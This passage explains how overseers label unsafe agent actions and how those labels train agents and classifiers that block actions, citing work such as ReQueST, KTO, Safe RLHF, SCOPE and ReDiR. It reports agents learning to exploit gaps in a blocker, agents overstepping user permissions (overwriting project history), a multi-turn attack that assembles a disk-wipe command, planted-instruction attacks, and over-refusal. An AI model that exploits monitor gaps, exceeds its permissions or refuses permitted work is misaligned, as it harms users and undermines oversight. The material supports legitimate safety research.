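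The agent didn't need to know anything about the blocker to learn this. It explored at random, some deaths got past the blocker and earned points, and it learned to repeat them. If the blocker misses a violation that earns reward, that violation can become common once the agent trains against the blocker, even if it was rare in the labelled examples. Developers therefore search deliberately for such gaps instead of relying on the blocker's error rate on old examples.

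Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes looking for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the blocker. They reviewed whole episodes, and also picked out frames that the blocker classified differently from the overseer. Retraining the blocker on the corrected labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 20. This was one correction in one game, so it gives little reason to expect the same factor elsewhere. But the review took less than a tenth of the time the overseers had spent collecting the labels, so it makes sense to check existing labels before collecting more.

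### The cost formula

The overseer's total time C is the time t needed to label one observation, multiplied by the number of observations:

C = t × N.

Most observations are safe, and the number that matters is how many catastrophes the blocker needs to see, which can be written K. If there are ρ observations for every catastrophe, then collecting K catastrophes means labelling N = ρ × K observations, so

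C = t × ρ × K.

In Pong, Saunders and colleagues spent 0.8 seconds labelling each observation. One in every 166 observations was an attempted catastrophe, and they needed 120 attempted catastrophes, so the labelling took 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio was that low only because the agent had just started learning. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples of the same simple mistake would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours.

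A safer agent takes longer to label, because the overseer needs examples of unacceptable actions and must judge more safe actions to find each one. Safe actions take just as long to read. For the office agent, suppose each action takes 30 seconds to judge, one in 1,000 is unacceptable, and training the blocker requires 500 unacceptable examples. Labelling then takes 30 × 1,000 × 500 = 15 million seconds, or about 4,200 hours, which is about two years' work for one person. If the agent improves until one action in 10,000 is unacceptable, collecting the same number of unacceptable examples takes about twenty years.

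Labelling only early in training, while the agent is still clumsy, isn't enough, because some mistakes only become possible later. For example, a beginner at the Atari game Road Runner never reaches the second level. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, might need 100 million frames to see every room with a ledge to fall off. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

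Blocking can make the shortage worse. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left-hand barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and hardly ever went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples of it shooting those two would take 70 hours of labelling. They solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

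That trick reduces ρ, and most later methods also reduce it, in more complicated ways. The other two quantities leave less room for savings. A person needs at least about a tenth of a second to judge even a simple image, and far longer to judge an office transcript. A classifier that learns from fewer examples reduces K, and Saunders and colleagues suggested having the overseer explain what caused each catastrophe so that the classifier can learn more from it.

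### Labelling imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed having the overseer label simulated behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, first records some behaviour in the real environment and uses it to train a model that predicts the result of each action. The model then generates hypothetical transcripts, and the overseer marks each step good, unsafe or neutral. A classifier learns from these labels, and the agent uses it to plan its actions.

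Inventing transcripts at random would waste the overseer's time, so ReQueST searches for ones that are worth labelling. It looks for four kinds:

- behaviour on which several copies of the classifier disagree;
- behaviour that the classifier rates most highly, because some of those ratings will be wrong;
- behaviour that the classifier rates as worst, which supplies unsafe examples;
- behaviour unlike anything the overseer has labelled so far.

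Searching for highly rated behaviour is a way to find something like the trick in the top right corner before the agent uses it for real. The search also has to produce something a person can judge. For each candidate transcript τ, it maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is the probability of the transcript according to the model of the environment, and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ at zero the search may invent impossible scenes. In a car-racing game, strictly feasible behaviour worked best. In a simple navigation task, the agent learned only when the search was free to place it anywhere.

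The most striking result came from that navigation task, in which the agent had to cross a square to a goal and avoid a trap in the far corner. The agent started far from the trap in training, so methods that labelled only real behaviour collected no examples of it, and 75% of the agents they trained failed when they were later started beside it. ReQueST's classifier recognised every unsafe position without the agent visiting one. However, Reddy and colleagues deliberately designed the task so that real behaviour would reveal nothing about the trap, and their "users" were programs that always gave the right label. They also trained their model of the environment on random actions, which could do a lot of harm in a real building or on a real computer.

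Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the programs with people. Their agent searched a 3D arena for apples. In one version it could fall off the edge, and in another it had to avoid touching red blocks. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to stay safe, and the researchers trained the model of the environment on these 160 hours of play. Labelling the behaviour simulated with this model took only 10 more hours. Most of the contractors' time therefore went into making the simulation realistic enough to use, rather than into labelling.

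Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training an ordinary reinforcement learner, which fell off the edge more than 900 times, even at best, before it learned not to. All of ReQueST's unsafe events were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The resulting agent was somewhat less skilled, though. It usually ate two of the three apples, while the ordinary learner ate all three.

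Most of this success came from curves rather than labels. For each clip, the contractors drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. When Rahtz and colleagues used good, unsafe and neutral labels instead, the agent could barely eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 invented clips showed an apple being eaten, so the classifier had almost no examples of the task to learn from.

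The contractors could also use the curves to show degrees of danger, with values that fell as the agent neared the edge. Some harms, such as those from sending an email, happen without a gradual increase in danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the robot lets go.

The work was dull, and some contractors idled or walked in straight lines. To find bad feedback quickly, the researchers trained a small model on the curves, sorted the curves by how badly the model fitted them, and corrected the worst. They repeated this process until they found no more problems. This is a more systematic version of the 20-minute check in Road Runner.

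### Asking only where the answer is uncertain

Once an overseer has marked a hundred deletions of duplicate photographs acceptable, labelling another adds little information. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives a method for requesting labels only when earlier ones leave it uncertain whether an action is acceptable.

Suppose that the only open question is how old a file must be before the office agent may delete it. The overseer has labelled deleting a two-year-old file unacceptable and deleting a ten-year-old file acceptable. These labels already imply that the agent may not delete a one-year-old file and may delete a twelve-year-old one, so labelling those cases would add no information. The cut-off must lie between two and ten years. A label at six years halves that range, and ten labels, each at the midpoint of the remaining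 range, narrow it from eight years to about three days.

Their algorithm, SABRE, does this for more complicated rules. It keeps every candidate rule that fits the labels so far, and the agent takes an action only if all of them permit it. The agent is rewarded for reaching situations where the candidates disagree about an action, but it must get there using only permitted actions, and it doesn't take the disputed one. The overseer labels the disputed actions between episodes, so it never has to watch in real time. These labels rule out some candidates, which gives the agent more freedom.

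The agent needs fewer labels per episode as the required precision increases. Let ε be the largest acceptable gap between the agent's final performance and that of the best safe policy. The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least 100 times as many episodes but only about three times as many labels.

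Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial environment with five steps per episode. Over 7,000 episodes, it requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met and took no unsafe actions. Its final score was similar to that of a standard algorithm that took many unsafe actions.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true rule must be among the candidates, the agent must have a fallback that is always safe, such as doing nothing, and the overseer must never make a mistake, because a single wrong label permanently removes the true rule from the list. But with SABRE, overseers label the cases closest to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, where they are least reliable. For an office agent, it probably makes sense to choose cases in roughly this way and have two overseers label each one before ruling out any candidate rule.

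### Interventions in robotics

Robotics researchers still use the 2017 arrangement, in which a person is ready to take over, and have recently worked on reducing the human effort it requires. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several earlier steps, including RLIF, a method that treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward, so the robot can learn from the interruption even if the person's correction was clumsy. This is close to an "unacceptable" label on whatever the robot was doing. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions to steer the robot's policy directly instead of only storing them as examples to replay.

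People don't intervene consistently. One operator may take over at the first wobble and another only when the arm is about to hit the table. Most methods estimate only the average result of an action. *GAINS* (2026) deals with the inconsistency by estimating the whole range of an action's possible results and choosing actions based on the worse ones. In simulation and on two real robots, this reduced unsafe exploration and made training more efficient than earlier intervention-based methods.

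*UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned model for much of the monitoring. The model detects when the robot isn't making progress and corrects it, which reduced human interventions and raised the success rate. UniIntervene++, from October 2026, also uses the learned system to determine when to hand control back, with a person available to step in if it fails.

These systems save an overseer much tedious work, but UniIntervene concludes that the main burden in this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. Robots often get stuck, so a model has many examples to learn from. Learning from such frequent failures doesn't help much with a mistake that happens once in 100,000 actions.

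### Planted hazards and present-day blockers

Developers can also lower ρ by generating tasks that contain a hazard, as SCOPE does. If hazards raise the office agent's rate of unacceptable actions from one in 1,000 to one in ten, labelling takes 42 hours instead of 4,200. But planted hazards reflect the dangers their author thought of. They also make danger far more common in a blocker's training data than in ordinary work, so developers need to set the blocker's threshold on ordinary transcripts.

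Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates how scarce real examples remain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the agent's riskier actions before it carries them out. This classifier acts as a blocker, but it is a general language model following written instructions, with more than twenty rules about what to block. Such a model can already interpret an action like deleting a database, so it doesn't need hundreds of labelled deletions to start working. Developers still need labelled examples to measure how well it works.

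Anthropic tested its classifier for blocking agent actions on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, collected from sessions where an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later. The company also generated 1,000 attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go. The classifier missed 17% of the real cases and 5.7% of the generated ones. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't prove that generated examples are easier, but it is a reason not to judge a blocker by them alone. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for real cases could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

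In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. In one case, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Outside tests have found worse results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites one in which the classifier missed as many as 81% of unacceptable actions and 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope. Anthropic's design lets the agent edit files within a project without the classifier checking the edits, which may explain some of that.

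A better use of planted hazards is to insert them into real transcripts and hold some out for testing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into real transcripts of coding agents. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, and Apollo tested it again on a set that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

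### When violations are rare

Even an overseer who rarely makes mistakes can produce a poor set of labels if violations are rare enough. Suppose that the office agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are unacceptable. The overseer catches 90% of the unacceptable actions and wrongly flags only 1% of the acceptable ones. She therefore flags 90 real violations and 999 acceptable actions, so only about one in twelve of her flags is correct.

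About 99% of the overseer's labels are correct, but Cohen's kappa between her labels and the truth is only 0.15. In eleven out of every twelve examples she labelled "unacceptable", the agent was doing its job properly, so training on the labels uncorrected is likely to teach it to over-refuse.

Having a second overseer check the flagged actions adds only 1,089 readings to the first 100,000. If the second overseer has the same error rates and judges each action independently, he confirms 81 of the 90 real violations and about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining flags are right. He also wrongly clears nine real violations, in addition to the ten that the first overseer missed.

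Anthropic's classifier works in a similar way. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage, which reasons before it decides, reviews only what the filter flagged. On real cases and ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% and raised missed violations from 6.6% to 17%. Applied to the same 100,000 actions, those rates would give:

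| Who judges | Flags | Correct flags | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 1,089 | 90 | 10 |
| One overseer, then a second look at flags | 91 | 81 | 19 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 8,585 | 93 | 7 |
| Anthropic's filter, then its second stage | 483 | 83 | 17 |

The best row depends on how much harm a mistake does. When Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks something, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so false alarms do little harm, and preventing a catastrophe would justify many more of them. False alarms in a training set, however, do lasting damage.

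The calculation for the two overseers also assumes that their errors are independent. If neither checks whether deleted photographs were duplicates, both will raise the same false alarms, and the second review will remove none of them. The second overseer should have something the first lacked, such as more time or access to the drive.

Rechecking flagged actions can't recover the ten violations that the first overseer missed. A random sample of 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged actions would include at least one of them only about a tenth of the time. It is better to train a classifier on the labels and recheck the actions on which it disagrees with the overseer, as in Road Runner. This works for lapses of attention, but not for a mistake that the overseer makes every time.

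The assumed 90% catch rate may also be far too high. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which the agent asked permission for its actions, and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product that did better, and the testers were trying to finish a task on somebody else's code and had not been told to look for danger. An overseer whose whole job is labelling should do better, but perhaps not after hours of reading harmless requests.

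With a catch rate of 13.6%, the overseer in the example would find 14 of the 100 violations, and an equally alert second reader would confirm two of them. Organisations that pay for labels can measure their overseers' catch rate by inserting known violations into the work, as Anthropic did, and comparing the rate at the start and end of a session. If the rate drops sharply, shorter sessions will improve the labels more than extra hours.

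## Training the agent on the labels

Once the overseer has labelled enough transcripts, the developers can train the agent by changing its weights in many small steps. Each step lowers the loss, a number that is high when the agent's behaviour fits the labels badly. Developers can define the loss in several ways, which differ mainly in how they use the transcripts marked unacceptable, and the simplest way is to discard those transcripts.

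### Imitating the acceptable transcripts

Write h for the transcript up to some step, a for the action the agent took next, and π(a | h) for the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action. Imitation, which developers usually call supervised fine-tuning, minimises

L = −Σ log π(a | h),

where the sum runs over every action in the acceptable transcripts. An action that the agent was already certain to take adds nothing to the loss, and one that it would almost never have taken adds a lot. Training therefore makes the recorded actions more likely.

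Imitation is stable and takes little compute, and it preserves the agent's skills if the transcripts show good work. But, like any training on demonstrations, it doesn't use the bad actions. The agent becomes less likely to delete old contracts only because archiving them becomes more likely. In situations where all the recorded behaviour was bad, the agent learns nothing. Discarding bad transcripts can also remove the most instructive tasks from the training data. If the office agent usually behaves badly on shared drives, most of its work there is lost.

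One variant, conditional fine-tuning, keeps the bad examples. Developers mark each output "good" or "bad", train the model to imitate both kinds, and ask for the good kind when they use the model. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared this with two methods that directly make bad outputs less likely. Those methods did better, although the gap was statistically significant only in models with at least 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

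### Making unacceptable actions less likely

Ethayarajh and colleagues then designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a loss for outputs that are each labelled good or bad without being compared with another output. It is named after the psychologists who described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

The method uses a frozen copy of the agent from before this training, the reference policy π_ref. It measures how much training has changed the probability of an action:

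r = log [π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)].

If the action is now twice as likely, r is 0.69, and if it is half as likely, r is −0.69. The reference point z is the average of r over the actions that the current policy would choose, and it measures how far the whole policy has moved. With σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), the loss for one label is

- λ_A × [1 − σ(β(r − z))] if the action is acceptable;
- λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))] if it is unacceptable.

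The total loss is the average over all labels. Lowering it makes acceptable actions more likely and unacceptable ones less likely, both relative to z. If a crude change to the whole policy makes the acceptable examples more likely, z rises too and the loss doesn't improve. The number β, often 0.1, controls how quickly an example loses its influence as r moves away from z. The weights λ_A and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts.

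#### One update for the office agent

Suppose that when the office agent reaches the contracts folder, it deletes the folder with probability 60%, moves it to the recycle bin and empties the bin with probability 30%, and looks for another copy with probability 10%. The overseer marks the deletion unacceptable.

At the start of training, the agent and its frozen copy are identical, so r and z are both 0. The slope of σ at 0 is ¼, so with β = 0.1 and λ_U = 1, the loss changes by 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 per unit of r. The network gives every action a score, and the action's probability is proportional to e^score. A training step with learning rate η lowers the deletion's score by η × 0.025 × (1 − 0.6) and raises each other action's score by η × 0.025 × its own probability. With an exaggerated learning rate of 40, η × 0.025 equals 1, so the three scores change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1.

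If the same step also includes an "acceptable" label, with equal weight, for looking for another copy, the scores change by −1, 0 and +1 (last column below).

| Action | Before | After one "unacceptable" label | After both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| Move it to the bin and empty the bin | 30% | 44% | 38% |
| Look for another copy | 10% | 12% | 34% |

The single "unacceptable" label made deletion less likely, but most of the lost probability went to emptying the bin, because that was the agent's next most likely action. Emptying the bin destroys the contracts just as thoroughly. A heavier penalty makes this worse. With λ_U = 10 and the same learning rate, the agent would empty the bin more than 95% of the time. The "acceptable" label helps a great deal, but emptying the bin still needs its own label.

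In a real network, actions share weights, so a label on one action also affects similar actions. Making the agent less likely to delete the contracts may also make it less likely to empty the bin, as the overseer would want. But it may also make the agent less likely to delete duplicate photographs, which can be the start of over-refusal.

#### Setting the two weights

Acceptable actions usually far outnumber unacceptable ones. If there are n_A acceptable labels and n_U unacceptable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

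λ_A × n_A / (λ_U × n_U)

lies between 1 and 1.5. Both kinds of label then have a similar total influence, with a slight lean towards the acceptable ones. They add that the ratio may need to fall below 1 where preventing harm matters more than doing the task well.

For the overseer who labelled 100,000 actions and flagged 1,089 of them, λ_U would need to be between 61 and 91 if λ_A = 1. But 999 of her flags were false alarms, and each would count as much as 61 to 91 correct labels on acceptable actions. Raising λ_U further for safety would train the agent harder on these mistakes. The second look at flagged actions should therefore come before anyone chooses the weights.

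The weights also affect ordinary skill. In one test, halving λ_A cut a model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it cut the score to 45.3.

#### How well it works, and where it fails

KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, the leading method based on comparisons, in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still did better than direct preference optimisation after the researchers had discarded 90% of the good examples, which is encouraging for anyone who has far more labels of one kind than the other. *MR-Align* (2025), a later project on factual accuracy, also used KTO with single labels and describes the KTO loss as robust to such imbalance.

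However, most of this evidence comes from chat, and Ethayarajh and colleagues took their labels from existing comparisons rather than from verdicts on individual answers. They counted the preferred answer as good and the other as bad, so many of the "bad" answers were presumably the weaker of two decent ones. These results don't show whether KTO works as well when "bad" means a destroyed archive.

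When r is very far from z in either direction, σ is almost flat, so the example hardly affects training. This protects the agent from some wrong labels, since an "acceptable" label on something the agent strongly avoids may well be a mistake. But if other training has made a bad action much more likely than it was in the frozen copy, the "unacceptable" label may have too little influence to reverse the change. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. They also say that one sign of too high a learning rate is that acceptable examples become less likely along with the unacceptable ones.

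Labels on single actions suit KTO better than labels on whole transcripts. For a whole transcript, r adds up the changes over every step, so if the overseer marks the entire clean-up unacceptable, training makes the forty harmless photograph deletions less likely too.

### Predicting the label

KTO learns from transcripts that already exist, but as training changes the agent, it starts to do things that nobody has labelled. Developers can deal with this by training a second network to predict the overseer's label and using its predictions to reward or penalise new behaviour. Let C(h, a) be the predictor's output, positive for actions it predicts to be unacceptable and negative for the others. Its loss is

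−log σ(s × C(h, a)),

where s is +1 if the overseer marked the action unacceptable and −1 if acceptable. The developers then use reinforcement learning to maximise

R − ν × C,

where R rewards the agent for completing its task and ν is a fixed weight. They usually subtract a further penalty for straying far from the reference policy, so that the agent keeps its general abilities.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained such a predictor for a chat model. Their crowd workers marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses separately for harmlessness and for helpfulness. The predictor learned from both the labels, which set the boundary between safe and unsafe at C = 0, and the harmlessness rankings, which showed which of two unsafe responses was worse. Replacing the predictor with a classifier trained for the safe/unsafe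 decision was much less effective at reducing harm. A developer who has only labels may therefore gain from asking overseers to rank some of the unacceptable actions.

The weight ν is hard to choose because it determines how much task reward is enough to justify a violation. Suppose finishing the office task is worth 1, and creating an open link raises the agent's chance of finishing from 70% to 95%. The link adds 0.25 to the expected reward, so the agent still gains by creating it if the penalty is 0.2. Dai, Pan and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, the model became helpful at the expense of safety, and with weights of 5 or more, it became safe at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a weight that changed during training.

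If the task score is between 0 and 1, developers can multiply it by 0 when any step was unacceptable and by 1 otherwise. This avoids having to set a penalty for violations that finished work could outweigh. But refusing the task also scores 0, so when there is no acceptable way to finish, this reward doesn't favor stopping over breaking the rule. The agent has to learn to stop from other examples.

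However developers combine the scores, the agent trains against the predictor, not the overseer, so it can learn to exploit whatever the predictor misses, as the Road Runner agent did with its blocker. The predictor also needs new labels as the agent changes. In Safe RLHF, the predictor classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only 84.5% in the second, after the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The test responses also changed between rounds, so the second set may have been harder.

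### Keeping violations under a limit

Instead of choosing ν in advance, developers can choose how much unacceptable behaviour they will tolerate and let training find the weight. The problem becomes

maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) ≤ limit.

The standard technique introduces a multiplier λ, which plays the part of ν but changes as training goes on. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the task counts for more. Dai, Pan and colleagues update it with

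ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit),

where α controls the speed. Each training step then gives the task a share of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a share of λ/(1 + λ).

In their third round they used a limit of −3, a starting λ of 1 and α = 0.04. Suppose the office agent's recent actions have an average cost of −2, which is 1 above the limit. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04, so λ rises from 1 to 1.041 and the cost's share of the next training step rises from 50% to 51%.

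Suppose the next ten actions are nine harmless ones, each with a cost of −5, and the deletion of the contracts, with a cost of +6. Their average cost is −3.9, which is below the limit, so λ falls back to 1.003. The agent then has less incentive to be safe, just after it has deleted the contracts.

The arithmetic is right, but the limit applies to the average cost, so very safe actions can offset a very bad one. Dai, Pan and colleagues started from a stricter condition, that every response should have a cost of at most 0, but replaced it with a limit on the average because the strict version is hard to enforce by reinforcement learning. An organisation can prevent the offsetting by giving every unacceptable action a cost of 1 and every acceptable one a cost of 0, which turns the limit into a maximum rate of violations. But a limit of 1% still permits one deleted archive per hundred actions.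 With a limit of 0, λ could never fall, and each false alarm would raise it permanently until the agent refused nearly everything. The organisation therefore still needs the blocker to prevent catastrophes.

Over three rounds, the share of responses that crowd workers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as much more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new labels and the later rounds added new hostile prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model answered single questions, so the experiment did not test harm that builds up over many steps.

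Later researchers have extended the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that handle images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists attempts to replace the constraint on average cost. Among these, HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets its safety condition, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

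Agents that act over many steps can have a budget for the total cost of a task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a system that predicts the cost from a plain-language rule and raises the penalty when the expected total exceeds the budget. This comes close to training directly on a labelling rule, although the result then depends on whether the model's predictions match what the rule's author meant.

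### SCOPE

The most informative recent experiment on a computer-using agent relied mainly on imitation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained SCOPE, a 9-billion-parameter agent that views a desktop through screenshots and controls it with a mouse and keyboard. They wanted it to finish ordinary tasks, avoid hazards and carry on where it could, and refuse tasks that were harmful or had no safe solution.

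They generated the tasks automatically. A chain of language models wrote an instruction, the starting files and a program to check the result. The researchers tested each checking program on a correct result and on plausible near misses, and kept the task only if the program told them apart. They then made a second version of some tasks by adding a hazard while leaving the user's goal unchanged. The hazards were

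- fake pop-up windows;
- on-screen text telling the agent to do something unauthorised;
- imitation websites;
- login details that had nothing to do with the task;
- notes with malicious instructions added at the end.

After every step, a detector checked whether the agent had triggered the hazard. On an imitation website, for example, any click or typing in the page counted, but using the address bar to go to the real site did not. A transcript's reward was its task score if no step triggered the hazard, and zero otherwise, even if the agent later undid the damage.

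A larger model attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 2,199 successful transcripts of ordinary tasks. They also kept 460 transcripts, from 914 tasks with hazards, in which the model had recognised the risk and completed the task safely, and added 81 hand-picked refusals. SCOPE learned to imitate all 2,740 transcripts, so its training included no examples of unsafe behaviour.

The next stage used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks and rewarded only task completion. The agent attempted each task eight times, and training made the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

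Kang and colleagues measured task success on 361 desktop tasks in a benchmark called OSWorld. They measured attack avoidance on 300 tasks in OS-BLIND, where the user's request is harmless but carrying it out in that setting causes harm. They also trained versions with parts of the data missing:

| Training | Task success | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
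| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary and hazard-avoiding | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary and extra refusals in place of hazard-avoiding | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three kinds, then reinforcement learning on task success | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Learning to do ordinary tasks better barely improved safety. Most of the improvement came from the 81 refusals, which were only 3% of the data. Without them, avoidance fell from 66.3% to 13.0%. Kang and colleagues think that training for task completion had given the original model no examples of when to stop, and that a few were enough to correct this. They don't conclude that the model had been unable to refuse.

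The hazard-avoiding transcripts helped the agent stay useful. When the researchers replaced them with more refusals, avoidance hardly changed, but task success fell by 6.5 points, to 43.2%. With 361 tasks, that drop is probably real, though one training run isn't enough to be sure. Avoidance fell by 2 points in the final stage, which is six tasks out of 300 and could easily be chance. A short period of training on task success didn't erase the earlier safety training, but a longer one might.

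Kang and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the avoidance score. It counts an attack as avoided whenever the harm doesn't happen, whether the agent finished the task safely, refused it, or got lost in a menu. Since avoidance depended so heavily on the refusals, many of the successes were probably refusals too, though the scores can't show how many. Some of these were probably refusals of tasks that had a safe solution.

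The labels are also narrower than an overseer's would be. No person judged each step. The detectors checked for the planted hazard, and the checking programs checked for the requested result. In one spreadsheet task, the researchers altered two unrelated cells in a correct answer to confirm that the program still gave it full marks. Ignoring those changes makes sense for measuring whether the agent did what the user asked. But an agent that overwrote the cells by accident would also get full marks, even though an overseer using the office's rule on scope would mark it unacceptable. Developers who use SCOPE's approach should have an overseer read a sample of the transcripts that the programs passed.

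### Other agents trained on good and bad behaviour

Several other groups have trained agents on mixtures of this kind, mostly agents that call software tools by name instead of looking at a screen. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) observed that many agents carry out malicious requests even when nobody tries to trick them. They wrote abstract sequences of harmful behaviour and used them to generate training examples. Their training set combines refusals of harmful requests with transcripts of harmless multi-step work. Training three families of open models on it improved their safety on the AgentHarm benchmark by 35.8% to 79.5%, with little loss of helpfulness and sometimes a gain.

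AgentAlign's examples teach the agent to act or refuse. Kang and colleagues describe a 2025 system from Sha and colleagues that adds a third choice. It uses reinforcement learning in isolated test environments to teach an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. The third choice suits office work, where the agent should often ask a short question before acting on something like an old contracts folder. It should also reduce over-refusal, because an unsure agent can ask instead of refusing, provided it doesn't ask too often.

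According to Kang and colleagues, FATE, by Yin, Li and Wang (2026), converts the agent's own failed transcripts into corrected ones for training, and filters them for security, usefulness, over-refusal and validity. A corrected transcript shows the agent what it should have done, which the "unacceptable" label on the contracts deletion did not. RUBAS, by Loye and colleagues (2026), replaces the single verdict with separate scores for the choice of tool, the details passed to the tool, the safety of the reply and its helpfulness. An agent that picks the right sharing tool but enters the wrong recipient can then get credit for the tool and a penalty for the recipient, but overseers have to make four judgements, each of which can be wrong.

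#### Harm spread over several turns

Labelling actions one at a time works badly when the harm comes from their combination. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user first asks an agent to write a function that returns the text of a delete command. The user then asks for another function that returns the location of the whole disk, and finally tells the agent to join the two outputs and run the result. None of the requests looks destructive by itself.

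The researchers' system, ReDiR, leaves the agent's weights frozen. Before each action, a small trained add-on reads the whole transcript so far and passes a compressed signal to the agent. To get training examples, the researchers described the harmful aim openly to the same model and recorded how it stopped. They then trained the add-on to produce that response from the original transcript, where the aim was spread over several requests. They made no correction when the agent already stopped safely, and when it decided to stop but issued the wrong command, they trained only on the command. A second term in the loss penalised any change in the agent's behaviour on harmless tasks.

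The researchers trained the add-on on 55 tasks involving files and tested it on 295 tasks with other tools. Attacks on the three undefended models succeeded in 41.0% to 63.4% of the test tasks, and ReDiR reduced that to 0% to 6.8%. In a smaller test with 30 harmful tasks, attacks never succeeded when the examples came from the model itself, but succeeded in 36.7% of tasks when they came from a different company's model. Dai, Ji and colleagues think the agent can more easily reproduce its own style of stopping.

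Their evaluation, unlike SCOPE's, counts deliberate safe stops separately. For one undefended model, attacks succeeded in 48.2% of all 365 tasks and the agent stopped safely in 34.0%. In the remaining 17.8% neither happened, for instance because the agent ran out of time or issued an invalid command. A score like SCOPE's would have counted 51.8% of attacks as avoided, though about a third of those were failures of this kind.

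ReDiR was weaker against a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for this threat, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against one model only from 20.7% to 13.1%. A rival defence, MAGE, reduced that share to 1.2%, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. The agent completed 83.5% of these tasks without a defence, 69.1% with MAGE and 88.7% with ReDiR.

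### Checking for over-refusal, lost skill and forgotten safety

ReDiR caused no needless refusals in 50 harmless tasks. That is a good result, but with so few tasks the true rate could still be about 6%. The choice of tasks also matters, because an agent that over-refuses will usually still sort photographs but may refuse acceptable tasks that resemble violations. The office agent's test should therefore include a request to delete a contracts folder that the employee has named and a request to share invoices with an outside auditor. Developers should count refusals, safe completions, violations and plain failures separately, because a combined score can improve while the agent gets worse at the job.

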